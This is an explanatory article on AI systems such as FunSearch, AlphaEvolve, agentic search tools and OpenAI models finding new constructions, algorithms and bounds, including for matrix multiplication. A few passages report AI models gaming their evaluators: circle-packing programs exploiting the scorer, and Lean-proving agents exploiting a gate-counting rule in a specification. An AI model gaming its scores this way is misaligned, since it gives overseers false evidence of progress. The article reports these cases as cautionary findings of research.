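The model wrote only `priority`, which gives each row a number. Its prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, ordered by score, and the model wrote the next one. If `priority` returns 0 for every row, the program goes through the rows in numerical order and keeps the 2⁸ = 256 rows that contain no 2. It rejects 021, for example, because 021 would form a line with 001 and 011, which are already in the collection.

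FunSearch found a priority function that yields 512 rows; the previous record was 496. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded, so it would take about 80 runs to have a 90% chance of finding the result at least once. Checking the result is much easier. Any two rows determine the third row of their line, so a computer only has to confirm that none of the 130,816 pairs has its third row in the collection.

The search returns a short program instead of a bare list, so people can look for a pattern in the program. In a related problem, the researchers noticed that one program treated the positions as four groups of three and that rotating the entries within a group made no difference. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry and raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from about 2.2180ⁿ to 2.2202ⁿ. People also found the pattern in the skew-symmetric schemes that AlphaTensor produced.

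FunSearch also produced a rule for packing items into bins when they arrive one at a time. The standard "best fit" rule puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rule does this only if the item would leave very little space, and otherwise usually uses a bin with more room. Suppose one bin has 35 units left, another has 60, and an item of size 30 arrives. Best fit puts it in the first bin, leaving a gap of 5 that few later items can fill. FunSearch's rule tends to put it in the second, leaving gaps of 35 and 30.

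On test lists of 5,000 items, best fit used 3.98% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.68% more. These lists had the same distribution of item sizes as the lists FunSearch used for scoring. Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart later tested bin-packing rules designed by language models on a much wider range of lists, and most of the rules generalised poorly compared with simple older ones.

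### From one function to whole programs

In Sequoia Capital's interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on science, described two limitations of FunSearch. It needed a template from researchers and a very large number of evaluations. AlphaEvolve can rewrite large programs and needs far fewer attempts. t3n's *Neuer KI-Agent von Google Deepmind geht die großen Probleme der Mathematik* quotes Jakob Moosbauer, one of the mathematicians behind flip graphs, who sees AlphaEvolve's strength in searching for algorithms that produce solutions rather than for the solutions themselves. That makes it usable on a wide range of problems.

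Google DeepMind tested *AlphaEvolve* (2025) on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It reports that the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%, and that most experiments took only hours to set up. In 11 dimensions, for instance, the system arranged 593 equal spheres so that all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

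Many of the gains were small. Buntz (2025), in *Why Google DeepMind’s AlphaEvolve incremental math and server wins could signal future*, reports a result on packing 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into a larger one. AlphaEvolve reduced the side of the outer hexagon from 3.943 to 3.931 by tilting the inner hexagons at different angles. It also lowered the upper bound in a problem that Erdős posed in 1955 from 0.380927 to 0.380924. Buntz takes the tilted hexagons as evidence of design that goes beyond remixing training data. The arrangement appears to be new, but one would also expect irregular tilts from a numerical search that adjusts every angle freely.

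A finite object can matter more when an existing theorem can use it. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes a search for "gadgets", finite structures that mathematicians use to translate one problem into another. These gadgets were for the problem of dividing a network into k parts so that as many connections as possible run between different parts. AlphaEvolve found gadgets more complex than the known ones, and an existing framework turned them into new theorems. Assuming that P ≠ NP, these theorems limit how well any efficient algorithm can approximate the best division, but they don't provide a better algorithm.

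General claims still need a proof. The finite field Kakeya problem asks for the smallest set of points containing a line in every direction, and AlphaEvolve found a general construction for it. DeepMind's Deep Think then proved the construction correct, and another DeepMind system, AlphaProof, formalised the proof in Lean, according to a passage quoted in a discussion in the Lean community archive (2025).

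AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres is short enough to follow by hand. When a job arrives, the scheduler has to choose a machine for it. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule picks the machine with the highest score:

```
score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)
```

The first two terms give higher scores to machines with plenty of room. The other two add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule gives lower scores to machines on which one resource would run out long before the other. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free scores −3. One with 16 cores and 10 GB free scores about −7.5, because the job would leave 14 cores free but only 2 GB of memory.

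Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the scheduling rule had been running for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had also found better rules for managing fast memory in two days, where earlier work had taken people months, and had reduced unnecessary writing in the Spanner database by 20%. These are the company's own measurements, and outsiders can't repeat them, but Google's use of the scheduling rule for more than a year is better evidence of practical value than a benchmark score.

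### Forty-eight products for 4 by 4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's most discussed result is a scheme that multiplies 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 products, one fewer than the 49 used by two rounds of Strassen's method. AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical optimiser, which then found the scheme.

Such an optimiser starts with guessed coefficients. Each of the 48 products has 16 coefficients for A, 16 for B and 16 for the result, or 2,304 in all. The optimiser adds up the 48 rank-one tensors, measures how far the sum is from the target table of 4,096 cells, and shifts every coefficient slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The usual difficulties are that it gets stuck or ends with decimals that are only approximately right, whereas an algorithm needs exact coefficients.

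Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a minimal version of this program. Over 15 rounds, AlphaEvolve changed how the optimiser chose its starting values, measured the error and took its steps, among other things. People fixed the tensor and the number of products in advance, so the resulting scheme is again a better instance inside a space that people defined. They specified much less about the form of the optimiser.

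Critics objected that mathematicians had multiplied 4 by 4 matrices with 48 products or fewer since the 1960s. Winograd published an identity in 1968 that replaces two products with one, apart from some terms that many entries share:

```
x1·y1 + x2·y2 = (x1 + y2)(x2 + y1) − x1·x2 − y1·y2
```

Each entry of a 4 by 4 result is a sum of four products, so computing it uses this identity twice, which takes 32 products for the 16 entries. The terms x1·x2 depend only on the row of A, and the terms y1·y2 only on the column of B, so each set takes 8 more products, for a total of 48.

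But expanding the bracket gives y2·x2 where the left side has x2·y2, so Winograd's method fails on matrix blocks, as does Waksman's 46-product method. AlphaEvolve's scheme works on blocks and gives an exponent of log 48 / log 4, or about 2.792, compared with Strassen's 2.807. The critics are right that 4 by 4 complex matrices can be multiplied with fewer than 48 multiplications, but 48 was a record for schemes that also work on blocks.

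In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic showed that the complex coefficients were unnecessary by transforming the scheme into one with 48 products and only rational coefficients. Their version works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2. This excludes arithmetic modulo 2, where AlphaTensor's scheme needs only 47 products.

### What the search changes in the code

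A record score doesn't show whether the search found a new idea or better settings for an old one. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues examined this in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) by recording 121 runs of four openly available systems on 16 tasks, six from mathematics and ten from AtCoder's heuristic contests. A language model sorted every change into one of nine types, and its labels agreed well with those of a person who checked 200 of them.

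The most common type of change was adjusting numerical constants. Changes to a program's overall structure were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.5 times as high. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically within the previous five steps. Most attempts did not lead to the best final program. Each run had 100 iterations, but the chain from the starting program to the best final one usually had only four to six links.

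Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and used a standard tuning method to adjust only their constants, with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. In one geometry task, the full run ended with a score of 0.521, while a tuned intermediate program scored 0.886.

Much of the later search in these runs was therefore an inefficient way to tune constants. This doesn't show that tuning could replace the whole search, because the intermediate programs already contained whatever structure the model had found by then. The runs were also short, and larger searches may behave differently.

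Comparisons with simpler methods also suggest that the model and the evaluator matter more than the particular rules for choosing parents. Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and others in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDiscover* that Gupta and others compared 30 fixed search strategies on equal budgets and found none reliably better than a simple baseline.

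### Letting the model run the search

In the original loop, the model only receives a prompt and returns a change. Coding agents can also read files, run a program, look at the errors and try again before submitting anything. Ishibashi and colleagues built a system called Vesper around such agents and compared it with OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of about 2.635.

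With GPT-5.2-Codex and 40 million tokens each, OpenEvolve produced about 1,500 programs and reached 2.541, while Vesper produced about 450 and reached 2.636. Fewer, more careful attempts worked better, although agents cost more per token. When Ishibashi and colleagues gave OpenEvolve (with the cheaper GPT-5.2) enough extra tokens to match Vesper's cost, it reached only 2.502. They ran each setting just twice on a single task, and the two systems differ in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of thinking longer.

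AgentDiscover, from Texas A&M University, also lets the agent decide how to search. The agent can look up every earlier attempt in a database, run its own experiments and change its strategy at any time. When it stops making progress, it records what it has learned, and a fresh copy of the agent takes over. In one test, each system used Claude Opus 5 to speed up a program for a simulated processor. For $100, AgentDiscover got the program down to 960 processor cycles, compared with 1,098 for the best competing system and 1,174 for OpenEvolve.

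It also lowered the bound in the Erdős problem to 0.38077, a larger improvement than AlphaEvolve's, and its programs would have won seven past AtCoder contests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues warn that most results come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance. Published solutions to the old contests may also have been in the model's training data. The researchers haven't analysed which search strategies the agent used, so it isn't clear whether the agent devised any of its own.

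### What the evaluator has to do

All these systems need a score that is quick to compute. FunSearch's experiments typically went through about a million programs. If each takes a second to score, a single computer needs less than 12 days, but if each takes an hour, it needs 114 years. Later systems make fewer attempts, which allows slower tests, but running a clinical trial after each attempt would still take too long.

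The score must also reward partial progress. A cap set with 400 rows scores higher than one with 390, so the search can build on the better program. If a program instead scored 1 for factorising a 600-digit number within an hour and 0 otherwise, almost every attempt would score 0, even one that contained part of a good idea, and the loop would have no basis for choosing among them.

Finally, a high score must be hard to get without solving the problem. In the circle task, the total area of the circles can't exceed 1, which limits the sum of 26 radii to about 2.88. Without a check for cheating, Vesper recorded scores above 10 billion. With the check on, a second agent rejected between 8% and 17% of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs as attempts to exploit the evaluator, but none from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that stronger models need closer checking, which is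 plausible, but their evidence comes from only two models and one task.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found faults of this kind in several evaluators that earlier studies used. When they corrected the evaluator for a signal-processing task, AgentDiscover's score fell from 0.926 to 0.795, a larger drop than any competing system's. It still came first, but by a much smaller margin.

Programs can also fit the tests too closely without cheating. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the AtCoder programs on the contests' private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. In one contest, a program's public score rose during the search while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points.

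### Proofs in place of test runs

Some algorithms can't be tested by running them. To simulate a general quantum circuit with n qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, an ordinary computer must track up to 2ⁿ numbers. Useful circuits may need thousands of qubits, and no quantum computer can run them yet. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, therefore uses the proof checker Lean to verify candidate programs.

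For each problem, researchers wrote a specification in Lean that stated what the circuit had to do, with blanks for the circuit, its score and the proofs. Teams of Gemini 4 agents filled in the blanks. A separate program checked every proof and confirmed that the agents hadn't altered the specification. For most tasks, the score was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, operations that are resource-intensive on an error-corrected quantum computer. The score measures partial progress, which a proof alone does not, since any correct circuit with a lower score than the last one counts as an improvement.

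The teams shared verified results through a wiki. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that they also met every four hours in a virtual conference to exchange ideas. The results for these tasks were:

| Task | Baseline cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine routine | More than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | More than 290 times |
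| Simulation for nuclear fusion | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Simulation of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

The fusion task simulates a fast helium nucleus moving through hydrogen, with 218 electrons and 216 protons. The number of steps depends on an upper limit on the strength of the interactions, and the baseline circuit has to allow for every state the qubits can represent, including impossible ones with many electrons in the same place. The new circuit converts the electrons' momenta into positions on a grid. At most two electrons can occupy one grid point, so the circuit can use a lower limit. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates. It also uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650, and together these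 changes account for the reduction.

Shirobokov and colleagues calculated the fusion baseline themselves, using a formula and parameters from a 2024 paper whose first author, Nicholas Rubin, also worked on the new study. For the enzyme, they first halved the published computing requirement by applying more recent improvements, which gave their own system a harder baseline to beat.

The agents made most of the arcsine gain without Lean. Circuits for this function can use a restricted set of operations that an ordinary computer simulates in seconds, so the agents began with conventional tests. At this stage they lowered the score to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 1/260 of the baseline. With Lean, they could then use other operations, which lowered it by a further 11%. The full 290-fold gain is measured against a less accurate routine from 2018, whose error of about one in a million is roughly eight times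 what the new routine permits.

Grover's algorithm searches an unsorted list on a quantum computer. The agents reduced its expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57 when the computer makes several queries at once and has to find every marked item. Earlier methods divide the list into blocks. The new circuit works with all possible groups of candidates at once and gradually shifts towards groups that contain every remaining target. Shirobokov and colleagues describe this as a new mechanism, and it is the closest of their results to a technique that others might reuse. Other gains came from combining or extending published ideas. For example, the circuit for the enzyme uses an encoding that earlier researchers had tried and found slightly worse than the standard one.

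Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) points out that the team hasn't demonstrated any of these results on quantum hardware. One run of the fusion circuit still needs about 100 billion T gates, while early error-corrected machines are forecast to manage roughly a million operations in total. Infobae notes that the figures come from Google, whose announcement mentions no independent assessment. Google has published the specifications and proofs, so anyone can rerun the Lean checks, but the checks don't cover the choice of baselines.

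Lean doesn't prevent gaming either. Some agents exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, a common type of quantum operation, and lowered the official count without improving the circuit. The proofs were valid, so the researchers had to correct the specification. A specification can also rule out better ideas. The enzyme specification fixed the mathematical form in which the circuit receives the molecule's energy, but people have made much of the recent progress on that problem by finding better forms.

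## Did an AI model find a faster way to multiply matrices?

The schemes that AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve found for 4 by 4 matrices have exponents of about 2.78 and 2.79. The records for ω are much lower and come from theorems about tensors of unlimited size. After Strassen's bound of 2.81 in 1969, Dario Bini and colleagues showed that approximate schemes also give bounds if their error can be made as small as one likes. Arnold Schönhage proved in 1981 that it helps to compute several unrelated products together. For example, multiplying a column of four numbers by a row of four takes 16 products, and a separate dot product of length nine takes nine more, but an approximate scheme does both with 17. Strassen's laser method lowered the bound to 2.479 in 1987, and refinements based on Coppersmith and Winograd's tensors took it from 2.3755 in 1990 to 2.371339 and, in 2026, to 2.371177. Andris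 Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed in 2015 that a broad version of this approach cannot get below 2.3078.

### OpenAI's three preprints

In autumn 2026 OpenAI released three preprints that lowered the bound further. According to Li, the first improved it only slightly, by using the laser method in a more elaborate way. The second proved that ω is below 2.258. The third, dated 2 October, proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers.

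The drop in the exponent from 2.371177 to 2.25 is about 28 times as large as the total drop between 1990 and the earlier record of 2.371177. For matrices with a million rows, n^2.25 is about a fifth of n^2.371, although this comparison leaves out the constants. NDTV mistakenly reports the earlier record as OpenAI's October result.

### A mismatch from 1987

According to Li, the heart of the new work is a technique that he calls the untwisting lemma. A calculation from Strassen's 1987 paper shows what it does. Given the numbers x0 to xq and y0 to yq, the task is to compute q results:

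```
zi = x0·yi + xi·y0     for i = 1, ..., q
```

These results contain 2q terms, but q + 1 products are enough to approximate them. Let ε be a small number. Then

```
(x0 + ε·xi)(y0 + ε·yi) − x0·y0 = ε·(x0·yi + xi·y0) + ε²·xi·yi
```

One computes x0·y0 once and the first product for each i, subtracts x0·y0 from each of those products, and divides by ε. The remaining error is ε·xi·yi. If x0 = 3, x1 = 2, y0 = 5 and y1 = 4, the exact result is 22, and ε = 0.01 gives 22.08. Bini showed how to remove the error by combining the results for several values of ε. The extra operations do not affect the exponent.

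Strassen's task resembles multiplying a row of two numbers by a 2 by q matrix, which also has q results with two terms each but needs 2q products. If one could convert Strassen's task into this matrix product, ω would be at most 3·log(q + 1)/log(2q), which is less than 2.322 for q = 3. However, i always refers to a column of the second matrix in the matrix product, while in Strassen's task it belongs to y in the first term and to x in the second. Coppersmith and Winograd drew attention to this mismatch in 1990. The laser method works around it by extracting many separate matrix products, which wastes part of the calculation.

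The untwisting lemma removes the mismatch when one performs the task many times at once. The combined calculation contains many matrix products of equal size that share one of their three tables, though the table is labeled differently in each. An additional polynomial multiplication can separate the products by attaching a different power of a variable to each. For q such products, this step increases the work by a factor of about two. But one can apply it to r copies of the whole calculation together, so the factor per copy is only the r-th root of 2, which is about 1.007 for r = 100 and approaches 1 as r grows.

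The lemma turns Strassen's 1987 calculation into a proof that ω is below 2.322, already a better bound than any obtained with the laser method. Li points out that the lemma's proof is a lopsided version of the laser method that adds polynomial multiplication. Researchers had known these tools since around 1990 but had not combined them this way.

### Packing polynomial products

To reach 9/4, OpenAI's third preprint replaces Strassen's task with polynomial multiplication, which takes unusually few multiplications. The schoolbook method multiplies a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients using ab multiplications. Interpolation needs only a + b − 1. It evaluates both polynomials at that many points, multiplies the two values at each point, and finds the polynomial that passes through the results.

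The difficulty is building matrix products out of polynomial products. OpenAI's proof relies on Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum, which compares tensors using numerical measures, and it does not construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives a proof that does construct one. It generalises a step in OpenAI's proof that obtains three polynomial products from one longer product.

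Suppose that A and P1 to P6 are polynomials in z with two coefficients each, and that one wants the six products A·P1 to A·P6. Pass's method first combines the six polynomials into five:

```
Ej = Pj − z·P(j+1)     for j = 1, ..., 5
```

Each Ej has three coefficients. One multiplies each of them by A and adds the results with increasing shifts:

```
A·E1 + z·A·E2 + z²·A·E3 + z³·A·E4 + z⁴·A·E5 = A·P1 − z⁵·A·P6
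```

All the terms in between cancel. A·P1 contains only powers 0 to 2 of z, and z⁵·A·P6 only powers 5 to 7, so one can read off A·P1. Since A·E1 = A·P1 − z·A·P2, subtracting then gives A·P2, and repeating this step gives A·P3 through A·P6.

Five products have replaced six, but they are longer. With interpolation, the six original products take three multiplications each, or 18 in total, while the five longer ones take four each, or 20 in total.

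The saving comes from the powers 3 and 4, which are still empty. Pass fills them with part of a seventh product, A·Q, where Q has the coefficients q0, q1 and q2. He adds ε·z²·q0 to E1, ε·z²·q1 to E2 and ε·z²·q2 to E3. None of these polynomials becomes longer, because each already had a z² term. The sum now also contains ε·z²·A·Q:

| Power of z | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
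| A·P1 | × | × | × | | | | | |
| ε·z²·A·Q | | | × | × | × | × | | |
| −z⁵·A·P6 | | | | | | × | × | × |

Only A·Q contributes to the powers 3 and 4, so dividing by ε gives the two middle coefficients of A·Q exactly. In the other results, A·Q causes only an error proportional to ε, which Bini's method removes. Computing the two middle coefficients separately would take three multiplications, so this method needs 20 multiplications in total instead of 21.

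In general, c products yield c + 2, a gain by a factor of (c + 2)/c. In this simplest version, c must be at least a + 2b − 1 so that the gap is wide enough for the extra product. For larger polynomials, Pass can use a smaller c if he lengthens each Ej by more than one coefficient.

### From packing to an exponent

Saving one multiplication in 21 is a small gain, but repeating the packing in several variables increases it. With two variables, x and y, Pass arranges the desired products in a (c + 2) × (c + 2) table. He packs each column using x and each row using y, so c² products yield (c + 2)². For c = 4, 16 products yield 36, and 26 of those 36 have the form that the later steps require. With 2d variables, the gain is ((c + 2)/c)^(2d), and at least one in d + 1 of the resulting products has the required form. If c and d are both 10, the gain is a factor of about 38, and keeping only the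 products with the required form loses at most a factor of 11.

So far, all the products share the factor A. Multiplying A by many polynomials is the same as multiplying it by a matrix with one row and many columns, and the packing reduces the number of columns. Pass then uses interpolation to allow different left factors, with an overhead of slightly less than a factor of two. He exchanges the roles of the two inputs and the output to get two more versions, one that reduces the number of rows and one that reduces the dimension the two matrices share. Together, the three versions reduce all the matrix dimensions but make the polynomials in the entries longer.

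One can therefore start with large matrices of ordinary numbers and trade them, round by round, for smaller matrices of longer polynomials. Each round divides every matrix dimension by about (1 + 2/c)^(4d). It also makes the polynomials longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/(c − 1) in each of 6d variables. At the end, interpolation multiplies the polynomials, with an amount of work proportional to their length to the power 6d. The exponent is the logarithm of the growth in work divided by the logarithm of the reduction in matrix size:

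```
6d·log(1 + 3/(c−1))     3     log(1 + 3/(c−1))
-------------------  =  -  ·  ----------------
  4d·log(1 + 2/c)       2      log(1 + 2/c)
```

The number d cancels, but it has to be large enough to make the fixed losses negligible, including the factor of two for different left factors. Pass's method then reaches any exponent above the following values:

| c | Exponent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
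| 3 | 2.691 | Better than Strassen's 2.807 |
| 10 | 2.367 | Better than the earlier record of 2.371177 |
| 100 | 2.261 | |
| 1,000 | 2.251 | |

For large c, the upper logarithm is close to 3/c and the lower one is close to 2/c, so the exponent tends to 3/2 · 3/2 = 9/4. Without the extra product in the gap, the same calculation would give an exponent of 3, the same as the schoolbook method.

After a finite number of rounds, the result is a fixed identity like Strassen's. It multiplies matrices divided into v by v blocks using r products, where log r/log v is as close to 9/4 as one likes. Pass's algorithm applies this identity recursively, as Strassen's does, to multiply matrices of whole numbers in O(n^(9/4 + γ)) operations for any γ above zero.

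### Why nobody will run it

Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Allowing different left factors loses almost a factor of two in each of the three versions, or almost eight per step. Packing has to gain more than this, which takes many variables, and each additional variable multiplies the number of products to pack together. A rough count from Pass's formulas suggests that an identity of this kind would beat the earlier record exponent only if it divided each matrix into more than 10⁴⁰⁰ rows of blocks. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no matrix will ever be large enough for even one step of the recursion.

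The new bound also applies to Levin's universal search, which is just as impractical. The bound mainly benefits theory, where computer scientists state the running times of many graph and linear algebra algorithms in terms of ω. Those running-time bounds all improve when ω falls.

### What people added

OpenAI's model supplied the untwisting technique, the three-for-one step and the first proof of 9/4. Within about five weeks, researchers had simplified the proof, extended it and found its limits.

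The original theorem covers complex numbers. Houxi Lü extended its key step to other number systems, and Amanov and colleagues proved the bound over every field. A field is a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the rational numbers or arithmetic modulo 2. Amir Shpilka, like Pass, gave a constructive proof.

Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, avoid the theory of the asymptotic spectrum altogether. They measure how much matrix multiplication one can extract from another calculation. For the product of an l by m matrix and an m by n matrix, a suitably scaled version of this measure equals l·m·n. Let f(a, b) be the same measure for polynomials with a and b coefficients. It has three useful properties:

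```
f(a, b) = f(b, a)
2·f(a, b) ≥ f(a, b−1) + f(a, b+1)
f(a, 4a−1) ≥ 3·f(a, a)
```

The last property implies that f increases by at least 2·f(a, a) as b goes from a to about 4a, so the average slope over this stretch is at least about 2·f(a, a)/(3a). The slope never increases as b grows, by the second property, so the slope at b = a is at least this large. The first property gives the same slope for the other argument. If both a and b grow by 1%, f therefore grows by at least about 4/3 of 1%, so f(a, a) grows at least as fast as a^(4/3).

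An *n* by *n* matrix product has measure *n*³ and takes about *n*^ω multiplications, so a calculation with measure *f* needs at least *f*^(ω/3). Multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes 2*a* − 1 multiplications, and the measure of this product grows as *a*^(4/3). So *a*^(4ω/9) can't grow faster than 2*a* − 1, which means 4ω/9 ≤ 1, or ω ≤ 9/4.

These proofs use OpenAI's constructions, so they aren't independent discoveries. But they prove each construction again, and Doğan and colleagues also published a formalisation in Lean. The upper bound of 9/4 is therefore much better supported than a result in a single new preprint normally is.

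Amanov and colleagues also obtained bounds for rectangular matrices. An n by √n matrix can be multiplied by a √n by n matrix using a number of operations that grows only barely faster than n², the number of entries in the result. The laser method had given this bound only when the shorter side was at most about n^0.321, and OpenAI's second preprint had raised that limit to n^0.465.

In their other main result, they listed the relations between polynomial products that the proof uses and the rules for combining them, and proved that no combination can give a bound below 9/4. Any further improvement by this route would need a relation or rule that isn't on the list.

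In 2013 Henry Cohn and Christopher Umans studied a looser version of matrix multiplication, in which each term may carry any non-zero coefficient, and proved a partial relationship between its exponent and ω. Li also uses the untwisting lemma to show in a few lines that the two exponents are equal.

### What is known about the model

OpenAI attributes the manuscripts to an unnamed internal model. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, the company warns that some results may have flaws and describes the collection as raw research output. The model received most of the problems in the October collection with a single prompt.

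It is less clear how much people steered the work on ω. A post quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAIが57年来の数学の難問「行列乗算はどこまで効率化できるのか」に決着をつける論文を公開* reports that the model had been working on a lower bound since the release of 6 October, which suggests weeks of further work on one question. The earlier preprints, which gave a slight improvement, then 2.258, then 9/4, also suggest more than one attempt. It isn't clear from the quoted passage whether somebody read each result and suggested the next direction or the model continued without help.

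The earlier work that the model relied on is easier to identify. Mathematicians had posed the problem, proved that a bound on tensor rank gives a bound on ω, and developed the laser method, approximate schemes and the asymptotic spectrum.

### The claim that 9/4 is the limit

Many researchers had hoped ω would turn out to be 2. Umans told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page preprint claiming that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field.

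The November preprint claims that no algorithm exists for any exponent below 9/4, so its proof has to cover every possible method, including undiscovered ones. It provides no new way to multiply matrices. The October result already implies that an algorithm exists for every exponent above 9/4.

The preprint also gives a lower bound for each matrix size. As Maier explains, a circuit that multiplies two n by n matrices would need at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For matrices with 1,024 rows, that is about 3 million, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method. Markus Bläser had earlier proved a lower bound of about 2.5n², or 2.6 million at this size. The new bound is higher than Bläser's only above 625 rows, but the gap keeps growing, and at a million rows the new bound is about six times as high. Because Bläser's bound is a fixed multiple of n²,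 it did not rule out that ω equals 2.

The proof starts by assuming that some algorithm has an exponent below 9/4. It then turns to an apparently unrelated task, testing whether all the words in a list are different. Networks of small tensors, each involving at most three bits, can carry out this test. The preprint argues that the assumed algorithm could be used to compress such networks repeatedly. But companion papers released on the same day claim that the resources these networks need can't fall below a certain level. Repeated compression would eventually break that limit, so the assumed algorithm can't exist.

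The value 9/4 comes from the geometry of the compression. The preprint assigns each tensor a number that behaves like a distance between the locations of its indices. The three indices of matrix multiplication form a triangle, and the critical case is a tripod with equal arms, which gives the ratio 9/4. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* reports that this argument is based on another OpenAI manuscript, which covers Euclidean geometry in the asymptotic spectrum. Specialists checking the proof therefore have to read several new papers.

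OpenAI has published a Lean formalisation of the theorem that ω equals 9/4 over every field. It covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, while the preprint's main theorem also allows division. This difference matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields one can remove divisions without changing it. But the formalisation doesn't cover the exact bound of n^(9/4)/2 for circuits with division.

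Maier read the formal statement, which is short, but didn't run the check. As of 30 November, he knew of no independent run of it and no public assessment by a specialist. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on algebraic geometry after a sign error was found. None of the three had been formalised, so Maier reasonably gives more weight to the formalised results.

He also suggests that the new value would explain why researchers had been stuck near 2.37 for decades. This is doubtful, because 2.37 is well above 2.25, and the 2015 barrier of 2.3078 is a better explanation. That barrier applied to one family of methods, and the untwisting lemma got past it. This is a reason to be cautious about the barrier that Amanov and colleagues found at 9/4, which also applies only to certain ingredients and would be compatible with a lower value of ω.

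The preprint mentioned earlier that claims ω equals 2 contradicts OpenAI's. An independent run of the Lean check and a careful reading of the short formal statement could largely settle the matter. If neither revealed a problem, the exponent over infinite fields would be established even before specialists had worked through all 111 pages.

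## Did AI models find a faster algorithm for 3-SAT?

Even the schoolbook method multiplies two n by n matrices in about n³ steps, so the only dispute about matrix multiplication is over the exponent. But for many scheduling, routing and design problems, every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Computer scientists often study these problems by studying one called 3-SAT. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a 3-SAT algorithm, found by an AI model, that if correct would disprove the leading conjecture about how hard the problem is. Experts are still reviewing the proofs.

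### Three variables, five solutions

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition, called a clause, names up to three variables or their negations and requires at least one of them to hold. For example:

```
(x or y or z) and (x or not y or z) and (not x or not y or not z)
```

The first clause rules out the assignment in which x, y and z are all false. The second rules out the one in which only y is true, and the third the one in which all three are true. That leaves five of the eight possible assignments as solutions. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula has any solution, and the counting version is to find how many it has. In k-SAT, each clause can contain up to k variables.

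With n variables, brute force tries all 2ⁿ assignments. A better method picks a clause such as (x or y or z) and splits the problem into three cases: x is true; x is false and y is true; or both are false and z is true. These cases leave n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 variables to settle, and repeating the split takes about 1.84ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that a 1985 algorithm by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer lowers the base to the golden ratio, about 1.618. The best randomised algorithm now takes about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, that is roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with 10³⁰ for brute force.

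The savings over brute force shrink as the clause length k grows. According to *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the known approaches to k-SAT all took about 2^(n(1 − c/k)) steps for some constant c.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the base for 3-SAT cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The record of 1.307ⁿ equals 2^(0.386n), so c can be at most 0.386. A subexponential algorithm would disprove ETH, because its running time would eventually fall below 2^(cn) for every c above zero.

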